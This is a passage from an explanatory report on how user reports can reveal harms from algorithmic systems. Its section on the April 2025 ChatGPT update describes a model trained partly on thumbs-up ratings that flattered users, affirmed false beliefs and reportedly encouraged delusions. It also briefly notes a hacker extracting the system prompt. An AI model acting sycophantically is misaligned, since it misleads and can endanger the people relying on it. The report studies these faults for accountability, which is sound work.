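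Figures for each service would make it easier to judge whether insurers fix the causes of the denials they reverse. If an insurer reversed 500 denials of one kind of therapy in a year and 480 the next, on the same number of requests, it would have paid for the therapy 980 times without fixing whatever led to the denials. The US government began a pilot in 2026 to collect prior authorisation data by plan and service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. The documents from UnitedHealth's AI Review Board may show whether anyone overseeing nH Predict ever looked at the denials that patients had overturned.

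## Users' reports on language models: a ChatGPT update and medical scribes

An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a scan will hear from some of its patients, because people appeal against decisions they dislike, but a chatbot can also do harm by giving people answers they like. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Users' public complaints helped to expose the fault within days, although users' approval ratings had helped to cause it.

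### How ratings became part of the training

Most of what outsiders know about the ChatGPT update comes from two accounts by OpenAI. VentureBeat (2025) dates the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to 29 April. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was published three days later and is more detailed.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals". Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

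The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", though it called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weight it gave each signal.

In a hypothetical case where the weight matters, a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan.

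| Answer | Main signal | Users' ratings | Score if ratings count for 20% | Score if ratings count for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

With these numbers, training favours praise once ratings make up more than about 43 per cent of the score. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery. The users who gave a thumbs-up did like the answer, but they rated it before they could know whether the business would fail. OpenAI later said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

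### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and in a trial, a small number of users seemed to like it. The trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. These show whether users are pleased, so, like the new reward signal, they could not show that the model was pleasing users too much.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

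Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy. The update was at fault even in conversations with people who enjoyed the praise, because the model did not behave as OpenAI said it should.

### Four days from launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, but users noticed. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues describe posts that showed ChatGPT supporting conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. In other posts, users complained that it had become worse at quantitative tasks.

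Some of the most alarming posts came from deliberate tests. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger. Such a test shows that the model could answer this way, but not how often people who were really ill received similar answers.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. The company says it relied on "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". Dai and colleagues consider users' public complaints essential to the outcome. OpenAI might have noticed the problem without them, but its own trial had just led it to conclude that the model was behaving properly.

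Ratings probably differed from complaints because people were judging different things. A user who rates an answer is judging a reply to her own question, perhaps about an idea she is proud of. When a screenshot is shared, thousands of strangers can judge a reply to someone else, and flattery is much easier to recognise when it is aimed at another person. The update also changed the model for everyone at once, so users could compare it with the version they had used the week before, much as Shipt's shoppers could compare their new pay with their pay under the old formula.

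Users could see the behaviour but not its cause, and only OpenAI could examine the reward signals. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the system prompt during the update and again after the rollback, and he compared the two versions to find the cause. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday as a quick remedy, so a difference between the versions would not show that the prompt had caused the fault.

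The rollback removed the update, but not necessarily the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which only compares it with the withdrawn update. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to announce subtle changes.

### A slower response to reports of delusions

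Other users seemed to develop delusions, or to become more convinced of them, over long conversations with ChatGPT. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) trace what the public and OpenAI knew about people's emotional involvement with the chatbot. The earliest press story they know of about ChatGPT-induced psychosis appeared in *Rolling Stone* in May 2025. OpenAI had mentioned a related risk, emotional reliance on the model, in its safety documentation for GPT-4o in August 2024. In August 2025, days before replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, the company published a post about handling users' emotional struggles responsibly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that month that the company had been tracking such uses "for the past year or so".

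The two August dates concern emotional reliance in general, so they do not prove that OpenAI ignored reports of delusions for a year. Still, the company began withdrawing a widely mocked model within four days, but took far longer to make a public commitment about harm that developed gradually and in private.

Someone who believes that ChatGPT has helped him uncover a secret truth does not see this as a malfunction, and he may give the answer a thumbs-up. Few of the people harmed notice the problem, so few reports reach the operator, as with a small underpayment. Relatives may notice much earlier, but they usually see only fragments of the conversation.

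Users can even complain in favour of the more pleasing model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, calling its successors "cold" and "soulless", and the company temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. Dai, Garcia and colleagues found 1,332 posts complaining about the change in the week after GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025. At least 406 of them, or 30 per cent, involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI estimates that such conversations make up only about 1.9 per cent of messages.

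A manager who counted those complaints would have concluded that the mistake was withdrawing GPT-4o. That may have been true for some users, since people can lose something valuable without having had delusions about it. But the posts do not show which users had benefited from talking to the model and which had an illness that it was making worse.

### What three years of posts could show

OpenAI could read its users' conversations, but outsiders had to rely on what people chose to make public. Dai, Garcia and colleagues collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, covering December 2022 to November 2025. Their software sorted the posts into topics without a preset list, so it could find subjects nobody had anticipated. A language model then labelled each post.

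Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 per cent of the forum in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 per cent to a peak of 3.8 per cent in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards at the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

That date is imprecise because the researchers allowed each trend to change direction only on the dates of 12 major model releases. They could not have dated the change to April 2024, when OpenAI was introducing a memory feature. They do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the rise.

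*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) supports the general trend with a different kind of data, participants' own conversations. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion grew from around 40 per cent to nearly 70 per cent between May 2024 and mid-2025. This is compatible with OpenAI's 1.9 per cent, because someone who has one such conversation among a hundred practical ones counts as a companion user in the study but barely raises OpenAI's figure.

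The researchers also replayed the posts to see when a monitoring program could have raised an alarm. The program checked for topics that had grown by more than 5 per cent over their past level, with at most a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. The earliest alert about therapy would have come on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update.

This result depends partly on hindsight. The researchers chose to watch therapy because they already knew that it mattered. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, but probably no one would have treated them as a warning. The result also depends on how topics were defined. With the definitions that the software learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, it never produced an alert about therapy.

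An alert would also have shown only that people were writing more about therapy, not that ChatGPT was harming them. A fifth of the therapy posts were personal stories about ChatGPT's positive effects, compared with 1.8 per cent of all posts. The forum also cannot show how common these uses were among all customers, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people post about what seems new or upsetting. Posts about programming became rarer over the three years, which the researchers think may be because programming with ChatGPT had become routine. The October alert would have given OpenAI a good reason to examine a sample of the ChatGPT conversations.

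### What the US states allege

By December 2025 the complaints had reached public officials, and 42 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies to demand better testing and safeguards, citing suicides and other harms linked to chatbots, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports roughly a dozen lawsuits by individuals, most alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

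Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, and used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make people dependent on it. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. California sued in November, also over safety claims it considers deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

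The states still have to prove these allegations. Their eight complaints, filed on one day, are also weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would be, because Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states have the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical.

OpenAI has admitted part of what they allege. It wrote in May 2025 that the April update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health. The admission concerns a version that was in use for a few days, and it does not establish that GPT-4o caused anyone's delusions or that the company designed it to create dependence. According to PPC Land, Florida quotes OpenAI's first account of the update in its complaint. Other companies may conclude that it is safer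 to publish less about their mistakes.

Florida also cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The ratio alone is poor evidence of sycophancy, because the right answer to most of the users' questions may have been yes. A better test would count how often the model agreed with false statements.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has built protections for teenagers, who spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average is weak evidence about the long conversations at issue. If 99 teenagers use ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and one uses it for five hours, the average is still only about 13 minutes.

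The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to award penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Because the states are suing under consumer protection laws, they may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled customers, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death or delusion. If so, the cases could end without establishing how often the model reinforced delusions. OpenAI's conversation records are the best evidence of this.

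### When the user is not the person harmed

Some of the people a chatbot harms never use it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she says he used it to write false reports, styled as clinical assessments, that described her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. If this is true, the model did what he asked, so he had no reason to complain, and she could not rate its answers because she was not part of the conversation.

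The same separation exists in ordinary medical care. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system submitted through a scribe app made by Abridge. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the app in 50,123 consultations. They left 467 written comments, covering 0.93 per cent of consultations.

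The researchers used software to group similar comments, discarded 77 that had nothing to do with safety, and grouped the remaining 390 again.

| Subject of the comments | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medication names, doses and instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Missing details in sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, misspelled names and how the note refers to patients | 61 | 15.6% |
| Errors and gaps in the patient's history, diagnosis or treatment plan | 60 | 15.4% |
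| Missing parts of discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or illnesses attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |

These faults range from wrong doses, which could injure a patient, to badly organised notes, which mostly waste the doctor's time. Doctors also reported that the scribe had recorded conditions their patients did not have.

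The table shows what doctors commented on, which may differ from what the scribe most often got wrong. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comments, and one of them left 151, almost a third of the total. The sleep medicine group seems to come mainly from a single specialist. When the researchers limited each doctor to ten comments, a group of 13 about sleep disorders remained, so at least one other doctor must have commented on them. But these comments are not enough to show that the scribe handles sleep medicine worse than other specialties.

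The other 415 doctors may have seen no errors, or they may have corrected the notes without telling anyone. The study cannot rule out that 5 per cent of notes contained a serious error, which would be about 2,500 notes, or more than six for each of the 390 comments. It also does not compare the scribe with doctors' own typing, which produces mistakes too. In a separate survey of 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes, some said the software reduced typing errors and others said it invented diagnoses.

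Doctors are well placed to report errors because they were in the room. But a doctor who notices a wrong dose will normally correct it before it reaches the patient, and she cannot report the more dangerous errors that she overlooks. Doctors' comments are therefore likely to underrepresent the errors that affected a patient's treatment.

The study collected comments only from doctors. Patients could supply some of the missing reports, since they know which illnesses they have had and what the doctor told them to take. A patient who reads in her notes that she has diabetes may realise that the scribe has recorded her mother's illness as hers. To estimate the error rate, the hospital could compare a random sample of all notes with recordings of the same consultations.

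### Where users can report faults now

Users of ChatGPT can rate its answers, but nobody outside OpenAI sees the ratings unless the company publishes them. Bug bounties, in which companies pay people who find flaws, usually deal with one flaw at a time, and public incident databases mostly collect news stories. Dai and colleagues warn that social media is a poor substitute for a dedicated reporting system. Sycophancy was well suited to social media posts because it affected everyone and was often funny, but a fault that affects a few hundred people with a rare illness may never attract attention.

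In 2025 OpenAI promised to let more users test models before launch and to give them new ways to send feedback. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by subject and does not depend on complaints, so it could in principle pick up uses that leave people satisfied. Neither approach gives the stalked woman or the misdiagnosed patient a way to report anything.

OpenAI's accounts of the April update also do not give the number of complaints, or the share of answers that users rated thumbs-down before and after 24 April. If that share fell while many users were complaining publicly, the ratings made the fault look like an improvement.

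## Testing whether many reports show a systematic fault

OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flattering after many users complained within days about the same behaviour. Most faults produce scattered complaints that nobody compares. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Researchers have found worrying trends in the bureau's complaint database, but Dai and colleagues write in their paper on aggregated reporting that they know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from these findings.

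The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) works differently. Patients, health workers and manufacturers report illnesses that follow a vaccination, and officials look for illnesses that appear unusually often with a particular vaccine. Dai and colleagues want something similar for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

1. People affected by one particular system report their own experiences with it.
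2. An administrator keeps combining the reports to work out how the system behaves.
3. Certain results lead the administrator to act, for example by restoring an earlier version of a model or gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

The first part excludes most public databases of AI incidents, which collect news stories about any AI system. Their counts can also be a poor guide to how many incidents occur. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared one database's monthly count of self-driving car incidents with the collision reports that companies must file in California. From 2019 to early 2025, the correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Counts also need to be adjusted for how much a system is used. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the database's count stayed flat while incidents per million miles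 fell, although the fall was small enough to be chance.

### Who should collect the reports

Suppose a ride-hailing company runs its own system for reporting wrongful deactivations. Staff can see that complaints began the day after they changed a fraud rule, and they can reverse the change that afternoon. But they can also ignore the results, keep them secret, or define the system's scope so narrowly that it misses the problem.

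A client that buys software has less control over it than the supplier does, and fewer reasons to hide a fault. A hospital can't rewrite an AI scribe, but it can tell doctors when not to rely on it and press the supplier to fix it. Duke Health, a US hospital system, has described adding a flag to its patient safety reports so that staff can mark whether an algorithm was involved (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*). The flag helps only if staff realise that software played a part. Drivers have no separate client to turn to, because the platform that deactivates them also operates the software.

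An outsider, such as a union or a regulator, can publish its findings or go to court. But it usually knows little beyond what the reports contain, and it cannot change the system. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of them, and that non-English speakers were the worst affected. YouTube commented publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. A regulator with a permanent budget and the power to demand the company's figures would probably be the best administrator for reports of deactivations.

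### Flaw reports and adverse events

Two other proposals from 2025 would collect different kinds of report. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues want to borrow from software security, where outsiders routinely look for flaws and report them to the maker. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes their three recommendations. People would report flaws on a standard form. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts. A "Disclosure Coordination Center" would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers have done about them, because a flaw in one model often exists in others built in a similar way.

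Under this scheme, one well-documented report can be enough because the developer can repeat the test. This works for a chatbot that anyone can question, but a driver cannot rerun the decision that closed her account. Her report may reveal little until someone compares it with others. Dai and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary and would use much of the flaw-reporting system to collect individual reports.

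In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue that the government should collect reports of adverse events involving AI, as it does for medicines and aviation. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, while users could report other harms voluntarily. Developers that reported promptly would get some protection from penalties, unless they had been wilfully negligent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also calls adverse-event reporting a "critical first step".

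A short list keeps officials from being overwhelmed by minor reports, but wrongful deactivations and biased loan refusals would probably not be on it at first. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that the list could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms. They also do not solve the problem that officials need figures on how much people use a system to tell from the reports how likely a harm is.

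### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, avoid part of this problem by comparing groups. They test whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the population subject to the system. For a bank's loan algorithm, that population is everyone who applied, whether or not they complained.

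Let *p* be the group's share of the population and *q* its share of reports in the long run. The administrator chooses a factor β and tests whether the group is over-represented by more than that factor:

Null hypothesis: *q* < β × *p*

Alternative hypothesis: *q* > β × *p*

If a group makes up 20 per cent of the population and β is 1.75, the alternative hypothesis is that the group sends more than 35 per cent of the reports.

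A group can be over-represented in reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. To separate these causes, the researchers define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. The ratio differs slightly from the reporting rate because it also counts mistaken reports from people who were not harmed.

The number of reports per person equals the share of people harmed multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio. Dividing the group's figure by the population's gives *q* ÷ *p*, so:

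*q* ÷ *p* = relative risk × (group's ratio ÷ average ratio)

Relative risk is the share of the group that suffers the harm, divided by the share of the whole population that does. Now assume that the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the average. If the test shows that *q* ÷ *p* is at least β, then:

Relative risk ≥ β ÷ *b*

In the researchers' example, β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, so the group's risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The invented figures below show a case where the ratio is exactly 1.4.

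| | Whole population | Group | Group compared with population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% of people |
| People harmed | 1,000 (10%) | 280 (14%) | 1.4 times the risk |
| Reports | 200 | 70 | 35% of reports |
| Reports per person harmed | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 times the ratio |

The administrator would see only the numbers of people and reports, not the other two rows, so the result depends on an assumption about *b*. But the administrator does not need to know how many harmed people stay silent overall, because the group would still send 35 per cent of the reports if everyone became half as likely to report.

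### How many reports are enough

A group can send a large share of the first few reports by chance. A standard statistical test can allow for this, but it assumes someone collects a fixed number of reports and tests them once. An administrator who wants to catch a fault early will test again after every new report. Each test is another chance for a false alarm, and if the testing continues indefinitely, one will eventually occur.

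Testing many groups creates a similar problem. If an administrator tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5 per cent by 20 and test each group at 0.25 per cent.

Suppose a union collects reports of wrongful deactivations and suspects that the fraud software is flagging drivers with an old phone model whose erratic location readings look like faked trips. The test can use any groups the administrator can record, so the union makes owners of this phone one of its 20 groups. These owners make up 10 per cent of drivers.

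The union wants to find any group with at least 1.2 times the average risk, and assumes that no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 1.5 times the average. It therefore sets β to 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. It will flag the phone if it can show that the owners' long-run share of reports is above 18 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of ever wrongly flagging any group.

#### The sequential Z-test

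The first of the researchers' two methods counts the reports from each group. It flags a group when its count reaches this threshold:

β*pt* + *C* × √(2.07 × *t* × ln(*n* × (2 + log₂ *t*)² ÷ α))

Here *t* is the number of reports so far from all groups, *n* is the number of groups and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. The first part, β*pt*, is the expected count for a group exactly at the limit. The rest allows for chance variation, and includes *n* to correct for testing many groups and log₂ *t* to correct for checking repeatedly. In the strict version of the test, *C* is ½ and the guarantee against false alarms holds for any number of reports.

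The table shows how the union's test could develop.

| Reports so far | From phone owners | Expected at the 18% limit | Allowance for luck | Threshold | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 18 | 9 | 16.1 | 25.1 | No |
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 23.1 | 41.1 | No |
| 200 | 70 | 36 | 33.0 | 69.0 | Yes |

Phone owners send about 35 per cent of the reports throughout, but the union needs almost 200 reports to rule out luck. Even then, it can conclude only that their risk is at least 1.2 times the average, although they send 3.5 times their share of reports. The correction for many groups raises the thresholds only slightly. With 115 groups instead of 20, the last threshold would rise from 69.0 to 71.6.

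An approximate version replaces ½ with √(β*p*(1 − β*p*)), which is 0.38 in this example. It raises the alarm sooner, but its guarantee is reliable only with many reports, so the researchers require a minimum number of reports before it can flag anyone.

#### The betting-style test

For the second method, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from a phone owner. After each report, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

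1 + λ × (*x* − β*p*)

The value of *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the stake, between 0 and 1. With a stake of 0.5, a report from a phone owner multiplies the gambler's money by 1.41, and any other report multiplies it by 0.91. If phone owners' true share of reports is 18 per cent or less, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, so a large gain is evidence that their share is higher.

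By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £400 is at most 1 in 400, however often the union checks the reports. That is the 0.25 per cent the union allows for each of its 20 groups, so it flags a group when the money reaches £400. If 36 of the first 103 reports come from phone owners, the gambler has £424, which is enough to flag the group.

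In this example, the betting-style test needs about half as many reports as the strict Z-test. The researchers' version also adjusts the stake after each report, raising it when the group keeps appearing.

The betting-style test has a much greater advantage for small groups. If the phone's owners were 1 per cent of drivers but sent 3.5 times their share of reports, the strict Z-test would need about 21,000 reports, while the betting-style test would need about 1,100 with the same stake of 0.5. The strict Z-test needs so many because it allows for as much random variation as if the group sent half of all reports, which is when variation is greatest.

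With either method, the administrator can rerun the test on the same reports with a higher β, and the guarantee still holds. The administrator can therefore start with a low β to get an early warning, then raise it to find out how strong the over-representation is.

### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. Doctors first noticed individual cases, and later studies identified the group most at risk. Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran their tests on the VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they arrived, to see when the tests would have raised an alarm. They used 29 groups based on age and sex, and accepted a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm.

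They chose β differently here, because they wanted to know whether a group suffered the harm at all. Let *f* be the rate at which unharmed members of the group report, and *h* the rate at which harmed members do, both as multiples of the average for everyone vaccinated. If *h* is greater than *f* and the group is over-represented by at least β, then:

Share of the group harmed ≥ (β − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

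The researchers assumed that *f* is at most 2 for any group. Mistaken reports alone could then at most double a group's share, so they set β to 2.

All the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The approximate Z-test did so after 34 reports from all groups, on 22 February 2021. The betting-style test needed 61 reports and the strict Z-test 69, which arrived by 28 March. All three also flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month the US authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. With β at 3, the tests needed 70 to 111 reports to flag men aged 18 to 29.

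The result is promising, but the researchers knew which illness to look for. In early 2021, someone would first have had to single out myocarditis from everything else in the database, perhaps because of the doctors' case reports. The order of the reports also helped. The strict Z-test raised an alarm at the 69th report, but when the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, it raised one by the 100th report in only about 20 of the shuffles. The real order may have led to an earlier alarm because many young men reported before most teenagers could be vaccinated.

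With β at 2, the test also supports only the conclusion that some of the young men really had myocarditis. To show that the vaccine caused it, researchers had to compare the rate of myocarditis among vaccinated people with its background rate.

### Mortgage refusals with simulated reports

The second example is mortgage approval, which is more like the other decisions in this field. In 2021 two journalists at The Markup, a US news outlet, found large racial disparities in mortgage approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues used the same public 2019 data, limited to about 183,000 applicants at three large lenders. They defined the harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income, and created 115 groups from race, sex and age.

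No applicant had reported anything, so the researchers simulated reports in three ways. In the first, 90 per cent of refused applicants with healthy debts filed a report, but only 10 per cent of those with the worst debts did. In the second, everyone who was refused a loan filed one. The third reversed the rates in the first, so that most reports came from people whose refusal was easier to justify.

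The table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm when β is 1.2. The brackets show the true relative risk of the first group flagged.

| Who reports most | Approximate Z-test | Strict Z-test | Betting-style test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with healthy debts | 85 (1.62) | 2,002 (1.67) | 638 (1.70) |
| Everyone refused, equally | 69 (1.59) | 1,546 (1.60) | 519 (1.65) |
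| Applicants with the worst debts | 60 (1.50) | 1,065 (1.53) | 403 (1.65) |

The tests found groups with at least 1.5 times the average risk, even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. These misleading reports made the tests raise an alarm sooner, and the groups flagged tended to be slightly less badly affected. The betting-style test looks like the best compromise, because it needs far fewer reports than the strict Z-test and gives the same guarantee.

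Testing with a higher β takes more reports. At a β of 1.8, the betting-style test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports on average, depending on who reported. When applicants with healthy debts reported most, the strict Z-test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 runs. A union with a few hundred reports could detect only a large disparity.

The theory does not explain all of this success. In the third simulation, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. With β at 1.2, the theory therefore guarantees a relative risk of only 0.44 (1.2 ÷ 2.7), so the test could have flagged a group that suffered less than half the average harm, though it did not happen to in this data. The approximate Z-test came closest to such a mistake with β at 1.6, when the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.05. That figure may be a fluke or a misprint, since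 the results at 1.4 and 1.8 were much better.

Neither dataset came from a reporting system for AI. One contained real reports about a vaccine, and the other paired real mortgage decisions with artificial reports. The examples show that the tests can work when reports arrive in the expected way, but they don't show how people would use a form for reporting an algorithm. A healthy level of debt also does not prove that a refusal was wrong, because lenders consider other things, such as whether an applicant has repaid earlier loans.

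### When the assumptions fail

The union's conclusion about the old phone depends on *b*, which it cannot work out from the reports. Suppose a popular online forum for owners of that phone encourages them to report, so that their report-to-incidence ratio is 3.5 times the average rather than at most 1.5. That alone would explain why they send 35 per cent of reports, even if their risk were exactly average. To check, the union would need a random sample of closed accounts, including those nobody reported, and only the platform can supply one.

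Under-reporting hides faults instead. If phone owners had twice the average risk but were half as likely to report, they would send 10 per cent of reports, the same as their share of drivers, and the test would miss the problem however many reports arrived. The test also misses a fault that harms every group equally, as the ChatGPT update may have done, because no group's share of reports changes. To detect such a fault, an administrator has to compare the total number of reports with totals from earlier periods and with how much people use the system.

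An outsider may not know the population either. If 20 per cent of drivers own the phone rather than 10, the limit rises from 18 to 36 per cent, and the 70 reports out of 200 are no longer suspicious. Populations also change over time, as the vaccinated population did when teenagers became eligible. Even an accurate headcount can mislead if owners of the phone mostly drive full-time. The fraud software then checks more of their trips, so they may lose more accounts per driver without facing a higher risk per trip. The union would have to decide which comparison matters before looking at the results.

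Coordinated reports cause a different problem, because the tests in their basic form treat each report as an independent draw from the same pool. Suppose 40 of the 70 phone owners reported in one evening after a union meeting about the phone. Without those 40, phone owners sent 30 of 160 reports, or 19 per cent, far below the 59 needed to flag them, so the meeting caused the alarm. A rival or a prankster could produce the same effect with false reports, much as people flood a film or restaurant with bad reviews.

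The union could ask everyone who reports how they heard about the form, then rerun the test without the people from the meeting. It should still investigate those 40 closures, because drivers who complain together may all be right.

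## Laws that turn complaints and access into duties

A union that suspects that a platform's fraud rule flags innocent drivers can count its members' complaints, but only the platform knows how many drivers it has and why it closed each account. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires platforms to share some of this information and to answer complaints within fixed time limits. Its rules on algorithmic management cover self-employed workers as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

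### One courier's deactivation, step by step

Suppose Kadri delivers food in a country whose law repeats the directive's wording. On 1 March the platform's software flags her for fraud because her old phone placed her far from several restaurants when she marked orders as collected.

Under Article 9, the platform should have told her in writing, by her first working day, the kinds of decisions its software makes or supports, the main factors it uses and the weight of each. The document must also give the grounds for suspending an account. The platform has to update her before making changes that affect her working conditions, and she can ask for a fuller version at any time. Italian inspectors had to visit Foodinho to obtain the weights in its riders' score. Under Article 9, riders would get at least the relative importance of the main factors without an inspection, though probably not the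 exact threshold for a fraud flag.

Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, including temporary blocks like those for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exception for decisions that a contract makes necessary. But it sets no standard for how carefully that person must review the case. Article 10(2) requires the people who oversee and evaluate the system to have competence, training and the authority to override it, and protects them from dismissal for using that authority. It is unclear whether the employee who closes Kadri's account is one of them. Courts may have to decide whether someone who approves every flag in a few seconds has made a decision.

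Kadri must receive written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. She can also ask for an explanation and speak to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss her case. Article 11 of the directive grants these rights for decisions that software has "taken or supported". That wording would have mattered in Amsterdam, where Uber argued that it owed drivers no explanation because its staff had made the final decision. The directive also counts software that sets the price of individual jobs as an automated decision-making system, so Kadri could ask why a delivery paid €3.10, a decision that may be too minor for Article 22 of the GDPR.

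A platform worker who thinks her account was wrongly closed can request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. Her union can make the request for her where national law allows it. Article 11 does not prevent the employee who closed the account from writing the reply.

The time limit for correcting the decision is oddly drafted, because it can apparently expire before the platform has to answer a request for review. If the closure infringed Kadri's rights, the platform must rectify it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which seems to mean the original closure. If she asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply, but on that reading it had to rectify the decision by 15 March, two weeks after the closure. National laws could resolve this by counting the two weeks from the outcome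 of the review.

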